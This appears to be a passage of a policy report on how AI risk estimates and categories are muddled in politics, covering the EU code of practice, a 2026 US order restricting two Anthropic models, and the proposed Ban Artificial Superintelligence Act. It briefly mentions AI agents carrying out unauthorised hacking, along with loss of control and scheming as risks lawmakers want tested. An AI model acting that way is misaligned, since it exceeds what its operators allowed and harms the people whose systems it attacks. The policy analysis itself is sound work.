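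People can also lose track of which danger a number refers to. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, said in September that "even a 5% chance" of a loose bioweapon, of authoritarians entrenching their power with AI, or of a rogue AI hacker wrecking the economy would be too great a risk, according to Common Dreams. Lawrence was stating how much risk he would accept, and he didn't attribute the figure to anyone. But a listener who had heard that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction could easily mistake it for their estimate of all three dangers. His remedy, a pause on new models and data centers, might prevent some future bioweapons and rogue hackers, but it would leave authoritarians free to use the AI they already have.

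### What current rules cover

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that make the most capable models and follow the code must always assess four "systemic risks":

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale
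- loss of control

The first three are mainly misuse, and the fourth is mainly misalignment. None is primarily structural, although the word "systemic" suggests otherwise. In the International AI Safety Report, "systemic risks" include effects on the labour market, whereas the AI Act uses the term for large-scale risks that come from the most capable models. Someone who read that both experts and the EU are worried about systemic risks could wrongly assume they mean the same thing. The list otherwise matches expert concern quite well. The MIT panel put weapons and cyberattacks near the top, and manipulation of public opinion came second in the AI Impacts ratings. Companies that follow the code must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

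#### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone, according to Fortune. The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no specifics about its concern, The Express Tribune reported. It withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

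Limiting who can use a model addresses misuse, and this order addressed misuse only by foreigners. Even if Anthropic had been able to check everyone's nationality, an American criminal could have kept using both models. The order did nothing directly about misalignment, since a model may pursue the wrong goal regardless of its user's nationality. It could even have made misalignment harder to detect by keeping foreign safety researchers away from the models they study.

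Yet *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) introduced the order as possibly the "pause" that AI safety experts had been calling for since ChatGPT came out. Those experts wanted companies to stop developing more powerful models for a time, whereas the order restricted access to two finished models and left Anthropic and its rivals free to train the next ones. A reader could have concluded that the White House had accepted the experts' warnings, although it had not said what its concerns were.

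#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much broader measure on 3 September and introduced it later that month. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. The other is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban both permanently, pause other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

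The word "match" makes a big difference because most researchers would call a system that merely matches people across many tasks artificial general intelligence, which half of the UCL respondents considered inevitable. President Trump blurred the terms further the day before the bill's introduction, when he told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). If that name caught on, a ban on superintelligence would sound like a ban on all AI.

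The sponsors of the bill to ban artificial superintelligence justified it with dangers that have different causes. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) first describes the summer's unauthorised hacking by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which was mostly misalignment. It then says that people recently used AI to create new viruses, which could lead to bioweapons. The ban fits the first danger better. A model that helps a terrorist make a virus need not match people at most other tasks, so it might fall outside the ban, though the pause and the new department's monitoring could still cover it. The international agreements are aimed at the race between countries. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders also mentioned the possible loss of "many millions of jobs" when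 he promoted the bill in December, but a ban on superintelligence would not stop companies from replacing workers with the AI they already use.

Some of the AI company employees who endorsed the bill held views well outside the typical range. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, as saying that an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Only one in ten respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. Other endorsers claimed less. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

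Critics object to the bill's effects and its wording. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that a ban would sacrifice medical advances and cheaper goods, though he accepted that advanced AI "presents real questions" (ITIF 2026). Reason points out that the bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use.

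This is a strong objection to the bill's name. The sponsors openly want to pause advanced AI, so they may not mind if the bill also covers current models, but people who support a ban on superintelligence may not realise they are supporting this too. Reason also notes that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" on that danger alone. AI already does part of the work of building its successors, so that bill would need to define carefully how much is too much.

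Two less ambitious bills show that lawmakers can be more precise. Senator Josh Hawley's bipartisan *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the government test advanced systems separately for several dangers, including weaponization, self-replication and scheming. The bill had not moved past committee when LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarised its progress. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the office of Rep. Brad Sherman, excludes AI "as a tool in human hands" and covers only AI that might develop its own objectives. Sherman also worries that AI could become self-aware, which is a separate question.

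The ban has not advanced since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Gioino reports that Sanders will try again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

The summer's hacking incidents, which the sponsors cited when they announced the bill, are much more likely to have prompted it than the warnings that filled the news in September. Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days after the announcement, and Sanders's private briefing for senators, whose speakers included Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark, came later still. The resignation and the briefing may have won the bill support. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* argues that the choice of witnesses affects which questions senators ask next, and these witnesses were more worried than the typical researcher.

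### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

The letter writers at Bletchley feared that governments would neglect everyday harms if they concentrated on extreme ones. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this among the public in their online experiments, but officials have limited staff and time, so the effect could be stronger in government.

Two cases support the charge. When Kyle renamed the British institute, he said explicitly that it would not focus on bias. The first draft of the EU's code of practice included large-scale discrimination in its main list of systemic risks, but by March 2025 the drafters had moved it to an optional list. Both decisions gave a present harm lower priority and kept the focus on severe dangers.

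But misuse, more than extinction, replaced discrimination on these lists. Kyle emphasised weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and three of the EU's four risks are mainly misuse. British equality law and other parts of the AI Act still regulate discrimination. These cases show that specialised bodies narrowed their lists, but not that talk of extinction was the reason.

Lawmakers' actions are evidence against the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from everyday harms. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including ones on deepfakes, watermarks and misinformation. California enacted laws that year against everyday harms but not catastrophic ones. In Washington, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group listed "doomsday scenarios" alongside changes to the workforce, existing law and national security. Only one of its nine forums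 in 2023 was mainly about guarding against such scenarios, while others covered work, elections, privacy and copyright.

Extinction warnings may still have drawn some attention away from present harms. A committee that spent an afternoon on superintelligence, for example, might otherwise have held another hearing on biased hiring software. To find out, someone would need to compare the time legislators gave to present harms before and after a wave of extinction warnings, and check whether bills on those harms stalled. The examples above come from a few governments and can't replace that comparison.

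### Does "experts disagree" delay action?

People who fear catastrophe make the opposite complaint, that politicians and companies use disagreement among experts as an excuse to wait. Ministers do use such language. In February 2026 a British minister, Lord Leong, began his answer to a question about superintelligence by saying that there was "considerable debate", according to Hansard. He added that some experts expect AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, and described the AI Security Institute's work. When a peer asked which risks superintelligence poses to jobs, a minister again replied that there is "a lot of debate" about AI's path. Ministers can therefore cite uncertainty instead of answering questions about everyday harms as well as extreme ones.

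Experts do disagree, and a minister who claimed otherwise would be misleading Parliament. But disagreement alone isn't a good reason for inaction. If half of a group of engineers think a bridge is safe and the other half see a 10% chance that it will collapse, the sensible response is to inspect it. The important question is whether the disagreement caused a delay.

California is the best-documented case. Business groups publicised academic opposition to SB 1047, Newsom vetoed it and called for better evidence, and the state did not have a law on catastrophic AI risk until a year later. The experts he appointed helped shape that law, which passed the state senate 37–0. Anyone who thinks SB 1047 was a good bill will think California lost a year and got a weaker law, while those who agreed with Li will think the year was well spent. Either way, the experts' disagreement about what to do about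 the risk seems to have mattered more than their disagreement about how serious it was.

Other explanations for Washington's inaction are at least as convincing. Cappelletti describes fear of falling behind China as one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions, and Sanders thinks Trump mainly worries about the economic effects of a slowdown. Neither concern depends on what share of researchers fear extinction. ITIF also did little to dispute the danger and based its case on the benefits of AI.

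The claim that experts disagree is most harmful when nobody specifies what they disagree about. Researchers differ widely on the probability of extinction, but the MIT panel largely agreed that developers and governments bear a high responsibility for most AI risks. A minister could accurately report the disagreement about extinction and still act on the panel's agreement about responsibility.
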